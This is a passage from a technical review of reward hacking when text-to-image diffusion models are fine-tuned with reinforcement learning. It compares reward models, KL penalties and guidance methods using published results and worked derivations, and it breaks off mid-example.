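which takes the place of the reward in the update. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. Three images that score 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 get exactly the same advantages as three that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, although the first set of differences may be meaningless. The developers of Pref-GRPO, a successor, blame reward hacking on this exaggeration, according to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026). Their method compares images in pairs instead of maximising a score.

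Many other successors change how training divides credit among the steps. DenseGRPO, for example, scores the posterior mean before and after each step and credits the step with the difference. Liu and colleagues report that this raised PickScore to 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, but a higher target reward is not evidence of less hacking. Another successor, Euphonium, adds a reward gradient to the sampling equation, so the division between the two families isn't strict.

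### Four reward settings on one generator

Hong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of what different rewards do under reinforcement learning. Their generator was Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image as a sequence of discrete tokens instead of removing noise. They trained it in four separate runs:

- on HPS, the human-preference reward;
- on Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present;
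- on ORM, a multimodal language model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- on HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted three epochs, or about 3,000 steps. The researchers tracked eight scores during training, including the three training rewards, the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and the image-quality network DeQA. For the HPS run, they plotted only the first 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

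Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the reward used but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore and two broader measures, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, showed no consistent upward trend under any of the rewards. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier but more moderate gains.

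Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours but less accurate objects, and adding Grounding DINO as a second reward did not fix the oversaturation. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM alone produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

All four runs also produced structural artifacts. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. Adding a second reward removes only the exploits it penalises, and neither of these two reliably penalises distorted geometry, since a bent racket can still be colourful and a detector can still recognise it.

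Whether the training made the images worse overall is less clear. Hong and colleagues also ran the tuned models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the images, and repeated the experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency with prompt, 1B | Consistency with prompt, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.5470 | 0.2420 | 0.4340 |
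| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 | 0.2960 | 0.4160 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5170 | 0.2905 | 0.4445 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5800 | 0.3210 | 0.4420 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5697 | 0.3185 | 0.4780 |

Whichever reward was used, GPT-4o rated the 1B model's images as more realistic after training than before. The untuned model was weak, so training may have fixed more flaws than it introduced. GPT-4o may also miss bent rackets and extra limbs, as existing reward models often did when Hong and colleagues tested them on pairs of images.

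Reward hacking is clearer in the 7B model. Training on HPS raised its aesthetic rating on WISE from 0.5528 to 0.6530 but lowered both realism and consistency. Training on Grounding DINO also lowered realism, though by less, while ORM and the combined reward raised both measures. The experiments are good evidence that each of these rewards fails to prevent artifacts. They are weaker evidence that training on an imperfect reward does more harm than good, which probably depends on how good the generator was before training.

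### Collapse to a single image

Clark and colleagues saw a different failure in 2023. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, but later the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture again and again.

They tried two remedies. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic network so that the generator can't rely on any single feature, but the images collapsed even with 95% dropout. The second was a bonus for LPIPS distance between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

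Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this and argues that collapse follows from the training objective itself. The core of the argument is short. For any distribution $p$ over images,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]\le\max_x r(x),$$

and the two sides are equal only if $p$ puts all its probability on images that attain the maximum. If one image scores highest, then the best possible generator produces that image every time. Dropout doesn't help, because averaging over it merely defines a new reward with a maximum of its own. The aesthetic predictor also ignores the prompt, so the same picture is optimal for all 45 animals.

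The proof is right about variety, but the reward still affects what the final image looks like. With a perfect reward, the generator would collapse to one excellent image for each prompt, which would be a loss of diversity but not reward hacking. If the reward is flawed, the generator collapses to whatever scores highest because of the flaw. A better reward can therefore improve the final image, but keeping the variety requires another term in the objective, such as a KL penalty.

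Other rewards in Clark and colleagues' experiments failed more gradually. Training on CLIP similarity raised the CLIP score but degraded image quality after many steps. Training on a reward for images that are hard to compress as JPEG files produced images full of fine texture, including one of an octopus with more than eight arms. A model trained on a mixture of preference rewards sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

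### Black silhouettes

In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with instruction following as the only reward. The training worked as intended on long, detailed prompts. On short prompts that only named objects, however, the generator tended to draw the objects as black shadows, which satisfied the reward literally.

A silhouette of a dog satisfies the prompt "a dog", and the reward measured only whether the image matched the prompt. A detailed prompt prevents this exploit because it also specifies colours, materials and surroundings, which a silhouette can't show. The same reward can therefore be exploitable on some prompts but not others, and a team that tests it only on detailed prompts would miss the problem. Zhao and colleagues responded by making image quality part of the reward.

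Their training method, DiffusionNFT, uses only the score. It converts each image's reward into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the update moves the generator towards or away from that image.

### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

Reward hacking can occur without a differentiable reward. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained generators without giving them the reward's derivative, and both efforts still ended in reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) describes rewards based on fixed rules, as well as those from a learned network, as highly susceptible to it.

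If the reward is smooth and the sampler is random, the chain-rule formula and the DDPO formula both estimate the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights. Practical versions depart from this, since DRaFT-K drops most of the chain-rule terms and Flow-GRPO rescales the rewards. But both approaches still optimize the same reward, so any difference in hacking should come mainly from how they optimize it.

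According to Hong and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Yinan Zhang and others on large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. The linear calculation for pixels gives this some support, because a method that uses only scores has to find a useful pattern by chance. Score-only training might therefore find large, visible exploits such as saturated colour and silhouettes, while gradient training might also find fine patterns.

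There is little evidence for such a split. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO, which receives only scores, eventually produced grid-like artifacts that faded in and out during training.

Differences in training speed also make the methods hard to compare. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. After the same number of steps, a model trained on the reward's gradient has reached a much higher reward and may look more hacked for that reason alone. A fair test compares models that have reached the same target reward.

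*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning methods by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then measuring other metrics. FID (lower is better) was 95.15 for DDPO and 101.4 for TDPO, but only 53.32 for B2-DiffuRL. The damage at a similar reward therefore varied almost twofold among methods that learn from reward scores rather than gradients, which suggests that gradient access is at most one of several factors.

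*Finite Difference Flow Optimization* even suggests that noisy score-only updates can do more harm at a given reward. Its method uses differences in score to estimate the direction of improvement with less noise than Flow-GRPO. At the same reward, Flow-GRPO's images had drifted further in style, which the paper attributes to accumulated random changes. A version using the true reward gradient came within one point of the main method on two of the paper's measures. That is close to the comparison we need, but similar scores don't establish that the images have similar artifacts.

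Gradient training on one reward can also raise the score on another. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2875, much less than the 0.3467 they got by training on HPSv2 directly. The two rewards are also fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so they may share weaknesses.

To test whether training on a reward's gradient makes hacking worse than training on its score alone, researchers could train one generator both ways on the same differentiable reward, with the same prompts, sampler and trainable weights. Some gradient runs would backpropagate through all the sampling steps and others through only the last, since truncation might itself affect hacking. At several matched levels of the target reward, people who don't know which method made each image would count the artifacts, and rewards built on different networks would score the same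 images. If the gradient-trained images were worse at equal reward, that would support Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis. So far the evidence shows only that gradients get a generator to a high score sooner, which leaves less time to notice the hacking and stop the run.

### When in the sampling process the shortcuts arise

Flow-GRPO and DDPO give every sampling step the same reward, based on the finished image, although early steps set the layout and late steps refine the details. Yan and colleagues argue that this mismatch encourages shortcuts. Their method, Stage-Guided Per-Step Optimization (SGPO), divides sampling into three stages. The first stage rewards the sampler for moving away from the initial noise. The middle stage applies the target reward plus a term that encourages exploration. The last stage penalises distance from the image the pretrained generator would have made.

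The theoretical argument for these stages is that uncertainty about the final image falls as sampling proceeds. If clean images followed a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, the remaining variance at a given noise level would be

$$\sigma_{\text{post}}^2=\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)^{-1},$$

which shrinks as $\bar\alpha_t$ grows towards 1. Real images aren't Gaussian, though, and falling uncertainty doesn't show that shortcuts form late. It shows that late steps have less left to decide.

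At an aesthetic score of 5.967, SGPO had an FID of 49.36, about half of DDPO's, and a PickScore of 21.56, compared with DDPO's 20.99. In another test, the researchers made PickScore the target and switched the stages on one at a time. Using only the middle-stage reward raised the held-out aesthetic score from 5.310 to 5.732 but left the CLIP score at its baseline of 0.239. Adding the last-stage penalty raised the CLIP score to 0.244.

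This fits the idea that late optimisation harms the match with the prompt. But the last-stage reward also penalises moving away from the pretrained generator, which might help at any stage. The experiment changes the timing and the type of reward together, so it can't show when the shortcuts arise.

Clark and colleagues tested more directly which sampling steps matter. They took a model trained with gradients from only the end of sampling, then generated images using its tuned weights for some steps and the original weights for the rest. Using the tuned weights for only the last few steps barely changed the images. A substantial difference required the tuned weights for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps, and using them early also mattered.

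The evaluators judged the overall look of the images and did not count artifacts. Still, the result counts against any explanation that ties shortcuts to the sampling stage where the reward is applied. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so a reward applied only at the end of sampling also changes the early steps.

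## Penalties for moving away from the pretrained generator

The most common safeguard against reward hacking during training is a penalty on the generator's output as a whole. The penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows as the tuned generator's images become less typical of the pretrained one. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) justifies the penalty on the grounds that it helps preserve the pretrained generator's general abilities and keeps the images close to those on which the reward is accurate.

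### The objective and its optimum

Fix a prompt. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained generator makes image $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the tuned generator makes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the tuned generator often makes images that the pretrained one almost never makes. Training then maximises

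$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can find the best $p$ exactly. Take the pretrained distribution, multiply it by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)}+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms in $q$ cancel and leave

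$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

The reward $r$ and $\beta$ enter the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$. If someone multiplies the reward by ten, they must also multiply $\beta$ by ten to get the same generator, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

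### A worked example with three images

Suppose that the pretrained generator can make only three images for some prompt. An ordinary image has reward 0 and a better one has reward 1. The third is an adversarial image that looks bad but has reward 6. The formula gives these probabilities:

| | Ordinary (reward 0) | Better (reward 1) | Adversarial (reward 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
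| $\beta=2$ | 84.4% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| $\beta=1$ | 74.3% | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 5.0% | 4.1% | 90.9% |

At $\beta=1$, we multiply the pretrained probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^6$, which gives 0.900, 0.272 and 0.040. Dividing by their sum gives the adversarial image a probability of 3.3%. Halving $\beta$ squares each multiplier, so the adversarial image's multiplier rises from about 403 to about 163,000, and its probability rises to about 91%.

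*GARDO* writes the comparison between any two images $a$ and $b$ as a ratio:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Image $a$ is therefore more likely than image $b$ when its reward is higher by more than $\beta\log\big(q(b)/q(a)\big)$. The ordinary image is 9,000 times as likely as the adversarial one under $q$, so the adversarial image's reward must be higher by more than $9.1\beta$. It is higher by 6, so the adversarial image becomes the more likely of the two when $\beta$ falls below about 0.66.

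No value of $\beta$ works well here. The better image's share peaks at about 24%, near $\beta=0.8$, where the adversarial image already has about 13%. Even at $\beta=1$, where the adversarial image appears only once in every 30 samples, it accounts for 62% of the rise in average reward from 0.10 to 0.42. The average is therefore misleading, and someone who looked at a dozen samples would probably not see the problem.

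The penalty does guarantee something if the reward has a limited range. If every score lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then a set of images with pretrained probability $\delta$ can have probability at most

$$\delta\,e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

at the optimum. In the example this limit is 4% at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$ it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A preference reward such as ImageReward has no natural ceiling, so nobody can work out such a limit for it in advance. The formula also keeps any image with $q(x)=0$ at zero, but this is little help in practice, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives almost every image some tiny probability.

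### Speckle and colour

The penalty is much stronger against some flaws than others. To see why, suppose that the pretrained images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that records how much the pixel values vary and how they vary together. Let the reward be linear, $r(x)=w\cdot x$. Multiplying the Gaussian density by $e^{w\cdot x/\beta}$ and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean

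$$m+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma w.$$

Gradient ascent on the pixels moves an image along $w$, whereas the penalised optimum moves it along $\Sigma w$, which scales each independent direction of variation by its variance among pretrained images. If the standard deviation of overall brightness is 100 times that of a fine speckle pattern, and the reward is equally steep in both directions, the penalised optimum moves the image 10,000 times as far in brightness as in speckle.

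The Gaussian, linear case is only a guide, because real images aren't Gaussian and real rewards aren't linear. But it suggests that a KL penalty should be good at suppressing pixel-level errors, which depend on patterns that the pretrained generator's images hardly contain. It should be much worse at suppressing value errors, such as a reward that favours saturated colour, because those images already vary a lot in colour.

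### From a divergence to a difference in noise predictions

Nobody can compute $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ directly for a diffusion model, because the probability of an image adds up every sequence of noisy states that could lead to it. Researchers instead penalise the divergence between whole sampling paths. The chain rule for probabilities splits this into two parts:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{path}}\,\|\,q_{\text{path}})=\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{path}\mid x}\,\|\,q_{\text{path}\mid x}\big)\big].$$

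The last term compares the paths by which the two generators reach the same image. It is never negative, so the path penalty is at least as large as the penalty on images. It can also penalize the tuned generator for taking a new path to an image that the pretrained generator would have made anyway.

The path penalty is easy to compute because each random sampling step draws from a Gaussian. At step $k$ both generators start from the same state $x^{(k-1)}$ and use the same variance $\sigma_k^2$, so only their means differ. For two such Gaussians the KL divergence is

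$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{pre}}\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

The sampler computes each mean as $a_kx^{(k-1)}-b_k\epsilon$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed numbers and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the network predicts. The state cancels when we subtract one mean from the other. Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{path}}\,\|\,q_{\text{path}})=\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{b_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x^{(k-1)})-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x^{(k-1)})\big\|^2,$$

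where the average runs over paths of the tuned generator. In practice the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network, runs both networks on the same noisy states and penalises the squared difference between their predictions.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* drops the factor $b_k^2/2\sigma_k^2$ and uses the plain squared difference. This penalty also works with a deterministic sampler, where $\sigma_k=0$ would make the factor infinite, but it is a convenient distance rather than a KL divergence.

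*Adjoint Matching* (2024) treats the same objective as a problem in stochastic control. Write the sampler in continuous time as

$$dx_t=\big[b(x_t,t)+\sigma_t\,u(x_t,t)\big]dt+\sigma_t\,dW_t,$$

where $b$ is the pretrained generator's drift, $W_t$ is random noise and $u$ is a control that training adds. The path divergence becomes the average of $\frac12\int\|u\|^2dt$, so training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_1)-\frac{\beta}{2}\int_0^1\|u(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

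In this form, the control can't change which noise the sampler starts from, so the optimum normalises separately for each starting point, and the final images need not follow $p^*$. *Adjoint Matching* removes this bias by training with enough added noise that the final image no longer depends on the starting noise. To learn $u$, it carries the reward's gradient backwards along each sampled path and fits the control to the result by least squares. More accurate optimisation doesn't prevent reward hacking, though. In the three-image example at $\beta=0.5$, a perfectly trained model produces the adversarial image 91% of the time. Chang and colleagues apply this kind of control cost to the path of a single image.

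### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

The early evidence for prevention comes from Deng and colleagues. Their method uses the formula for $p^*$ directly. For two images $a$ and $b$ made from the same prompt, the unknown $Z$ cancels:

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p^*(b)}{q(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

PRDP applies this identity to whole sampling paths and trains the generator, by least squares, to make the left side match the right.

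PRDP's KL penalty was tested by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Each run lasted 250 epochs and scored 512 images per epoch. DDPO, which had no KL penalty, ignored the prompts by the end of training and made similar images for every animal. PRDP did the same with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=10$, it still drew the requested animals and had a clearly higher aesthetic score than the untuned model. HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used as training rewards, also rose as $\beta$ increased.

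The $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=10$ runs used the same training method, so comparing them gives good evidence that a strong penalty changes the outcome of a run of fixed length. But the runs ended with different aesthetic scores. An unpenalised run stopped early, at the score the $\beta=10$ run reached, might also have kept the animals in its images.

The better-looking images in the paper's main experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. Those runs optimised HPSv2, PickScore or a mixture of rewards, with $\beta$ at $3\times10^{-5}$ or less. At $\beta = 3\times10^{-5}$, the formula implies that a rise of 0.001 in HPSv2 multiplies an image's odds by about $3\times10^{14}$. A penalty that weak hardly constrains the optimum, so something else must have limited those runs, such as the length of training.

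*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* seems to take the opposite side, because it claims to prove that reward hacking is inevitable. Its proof rests on these premises:

- The objective is the expected reward alone, with no penalty.
- The generator can represent any distribution over images.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.
- The reward has no flat region at its maximum.

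The theorem proves that "reward hacking", meaning collapse onto one or a few images, is inevitable without a penalty. The proof doesn't apply when $\beta$ is positive, because the optimum $p^*$ then gives some probability to every image that the pretrained generator can make. The theorem therefore supports using a penalty and doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues.

The paper objects to KL penalties on practical grounds, because a team has to search for the right weight again each time it changes the generator, which is expensive. It tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, with penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL made good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

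Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that the penalty only delays reward hacking. It slowed the growth of the reward, but when penalised and unpenalised runs reached comparable rewards, their images showed similar kinds of hacking. With preference rewards, the images often had recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Hacking was typically worse with rewards that check facts about the image, producing missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. Liang and colleagues judged the similarity between runs by how the images look, and don't support it with scores at matched rewards.

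*GARDO* reports results close to the comparison we need. It trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, the score-only method that Zhao and colleagues also used. The target reward is GenEval, which tests whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Diversity is measured as the average distance between the features of images made from the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | GenEval (target) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
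|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 4.87 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 | 13.70 |

At a GenEval score of 0.90, the penalised model still had a higher HPSv3 score than the untuned model, while the unpenalised model, at 0.94, had lost almost half of its HPSv3 score. This counts against the claim that hacking looks the same at equal reward, although the two GenEval scores aren't quite equal and the last few points may be the most damaging. The two penalised rows support the view that the penalty delays hacking. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the target score kept rising while every held-out score in the table fell, and PickScore ended below its starting value.

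The theory helps to reconcile these results. No distribution with the same average reward as $p^*$ has a lower KL divergence from the pretrained generator, because it would then score higher on $J$, which $p^*$ maximises. A fully trained penalised generator has therefore moved as little as possible for the reward it achieves. Whether it is hacked depends on how high that reward is. In the three-image example, the average reward can exceed 1 only if the generator sometimes produces the adversarial image. The optimum at $\beta=0.5$ averages 5.49, and any distribution with that average must give the adversarial image a probability of at least 89.8%, whatever penalty produced it.

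A penalty can therefore prevent hacking as long as good images can earn the reward that training reaches. Good images can attain the maximum GenEval score, so a penalty can help there. A preference score with no ceiling can keep rising after the images have stopped improving. Beyond that point, the penalty can only slow the exploitation or stop it by keeping the reward from rising further. For a fixed $\beta$, a fully trained generator stops at $p^*$. If $\beta$ is too small to hold the reward down, we should expect the penalty only to delay hacking.

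### Changing where and when the penalty applies

Several methods try to keep the benefits of a KL penalty without slowing training so much.

The cheapest acts after training. Clark and colleagues multiply the LoRA weights that training produced, $\Delta\theta$, by a number $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{pre}}+s\,\Delta\theta.$$

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* interprets scaling the weight change as a penalty on the weights. Suppose the training loss is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta_{\text{pre}}+\Delta\theta$. Adding $c$ times a squared distance from the pretrained weights then moves the minimum to $\theta_{\text{pre}}+s\Delta\theta$, where $s=1/(1+c)$, provided the distance uses the same curvature matrix as the loss. These are strong assumptions, since reward training often stops before it reaches any minimum. In the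 paper's tests, scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to do better for those trained on HPSv2. Scaling requires no extra training, but it weakens useful changes along with exploits.

Another approach uses the pretrained generator early in sampling and the tuned one late. *ImageReFL* (2025) switches between them partway through, so that the pretrained generator sets the layout. Annealed Importance Guidance, which *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduced, makes the change gradual by mixing their predictions:

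$$\epsilon=\gamma_t\,\epsilon_{\text{pre}}+(1-\gamma_t)\,\epsilon_\theta,$$

with $\gamma_t$ falling from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The paper argues that a KL penalty on every step is wasteful. Variety between images arises early, so restraint matters most there, while restraint on the late steps mainly stops the generator from adopting the style that the reward favours.

On the paper's automatic measures, the gradual mixture gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either the KL penalty or scaled weights. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred it to unpenalised DRaFT for diversity and quality, but the study did not compare it with a KL penalty. The method also assumes that a high-reward image lies near the image the pretrained generator has begun to produce. This is plausible when the change needed is one of style, but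 not when the image has the wrong number of objects, and the paper reports little improvement in how well images matched their prompts. Clark and colleagues' experiment with mixed weights suggests another drawback, since the tuned weights barely changed the images when they acted only on the last few steps.

*GARDO* keeps the penalty during training but applies it only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the target reward, then subtracts the average of the same share on two other rewards, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. A large difference means the target reward ranks the image much higher than the others do. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences, and *GARDO* adjusts that percentage during training.

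The method also replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL term passes a threshold, or after at most 100 training steps. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but the penalty no longer has a fixed reference. If an ordinary KL penalty applied to every image and each stage between replacements reached its optimum, the distribution after $n$ stages would be proportional to $q(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\beta}$, the same as a single stage at strength $\beta/n$. Two stages at $\beta=1$ would take the adversarial image in our example from 0.01% to 3% and then to 91%. Real stages stop well short of their optimum, so the drift is slower, and the method relies on its selective penalty to keep the generator from drifting toward bad images.

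With Flow-GRPO, the selective penalty and moving reference together gave a GenEval score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 8.61. A uniform penalty gave 0.81 and 10.17, and no penalty gave 0.94 and 6.91. The untuned model's HPSv3 score was 9.70, so the selective penalty prevented much of the loss but not all of it. Adding a term that favours images unlike others in their group raised HPSv3 to 9.27. The full method did better with DiffusionNFT, reaching 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, although diversity still fell from 21.84 to 14.57.

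The paper also reports ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen measures. They aren't fully held out, because the method uses them to help choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are the better checks.

A uniform penalty can limit what a model learns. *GARDO* trained models on prompts with one to nine objects and then tested them on prompts for ten, which the untuned model got right 1% of the time. Flow-GRPO reached 9% at $\beta=0.04$, 27% at $\beta=0.01$ and 28% with no penalty, while *GARDO*'s method reached 38%. The KL penalty depends only on how rare a picture is under the pretrained generator, so it discourages correct pictures of ten objects as well as adversarial pictures.

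Centered Reward Distillation keeps a KL penalty but adapts its strength to the reward. The penalty is weaker early in training, so the generator can learn quickly, and stronger later, when high scores are more likely to come from flaws in the reward. Raising $\beta$ moves the optimum back towards the pretrained distribution. Somebody still has to choose how fast the penalty should grow.

### Why a typical image need not resemble the source

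The objective $J(p)$ depends on the prompt and the generated image but not on the source image. In the earlier example of a portrait whose sitter should smile, the pretrained generator may be equally likely to draw this sitter smiling and a stranger smiling. If the reward is 2.0 for the sitter and 2.1 for the stranger, then at $\beta=0.5$ the optimum makes the stranger $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ times as likely as the sitter. A generator that always ignored the source and drew from its pretrained distribution would incur no penalty.

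The penalty can even favor images that are less faithful to the source. Suppose the sitter has one blue eye and one brown eye, or stands in front of a crooked tower. These details are rare under $q$, so an image that loses them may be more probable than one that keeps them. A generator that always returned the same photograph $x$ would preserve it perfectly, but its KL divergence from $q$ would be $-\log q(x)$, which is very large for any single photograph.

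Some editors take the source image as an input, so their pretrained distribution is $q(x\mid\text{source},\text{instruction})$. A KL penalty then gives the source some indirect protection, because the pretrained editor usually preserves much of it. But if the pretrained editor replaces the sitter with a stranger once in 10,000 edits and the stranger's reward is higher by 6, then by the formula for $p^*$ the failure rate rises to about 4% at $\beta=1$ and about 94% at $\beta=0.5$. Protecting a particular photograph directly requires comparing the edited image, or the path that leads to it, with that photograph.

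## Guiding the sampling process with a reward, and where the source is lost

Training-free guidance leaves the generator's weights frozen and steers each image during sampling. This seems well suited to editing, because inversion recovers the noisy states that lead to a particular source photograph, and guidance can start from one of those states instead of from random noise. But the photograph affects the result only through that starting state. Every later step adds the reward's gradient to the generator's usual direction without comparing either with the photograph.

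### One guided step

Suppose the sampler is at the noisy state $x_t$ and is about to move to a slightly cleaner state $x_{t'}$. A guided step has four parts:

1. The generator predicts the noise in $x_t$, which gives the posterior mean $\hat x_1$.
2. The reward network scores $\hat x_1$, after the decoder has expanded it into pixels if the generator works on compressed images.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score to $\hat x_1$, and then through the generator to $x_t$.
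4. The sampler takes its ordinary step and adds the gradient, multiplied by the guidance scale $\rho_t$:

$$x_{t'}=\text{step}(x_t)+\rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_1(x_t)).$$

The sampler repeats this until the image is finished.

Sending the gradient through the generator makes guidance safer than gradient ascent on the pixels. By the chain rule, $\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_1)=J^\top\nabla r(\hat x_1)$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the posterior mean with respect to the noisy state. For a perfectly trained diffusion model,

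$$J=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\text{Cov}[x_1\mid x_t].$$

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have led to $x_t$ differ from one another. If they differ in pose but barely in fine speckle, multiplying by $J^\top$ keeps the part of the gradient that changes the pose and removes most of the part that changes the speckle. A KL penalty filters the reward in a similar way. But a real network only approximates the ideal $J$, and guidance with an ordinary classifier can still produce the wrong image with a low loss.

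### Scoring an average image

The usual goal of guidance is to sample from the reward-weighted distribution $p^*(x)\propto q(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If we draw images from $p^*$ and add noise to them, the noisy states have density

$$p^*_t(x_t)=\frac1Z\,q_t(x_t)\,\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_1)/\beta}\mid x_t\big],$$

where $q_t$ is the density of the pretrained generator's noisy states. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the generator's ordinary term plus a guidance term. Shen and colleagues compare this exact guidance term with the one that training-free methods use:

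$$\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_1)/\beta}\mid x_t\big]}_{\text{exact}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\tfrac1\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(\mathbb E[x_1\mid x_t]\big)}_{\text{training-free}}.$$

The exact term scores every possible clean image and then averages, whereas the training-free term scores the average image once. The two agree if the reward is linear and the possible images follow a Gaussian whose covariance doesn't depend on $x_t$. Otherwise they can point in different directions.

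A small example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the generator makes only two images, equally often. One shows a post on the left side of a blank wall, coded as $x_1=-1$, and the other shows the post on the right, coded as $x_1=1$. Numbers in between are blends, and 0 shows both posts faintly. Let the reward be $r(x)=1-x^2$, so both sharp images score 0 and their average, the blend at 0, scores 1.

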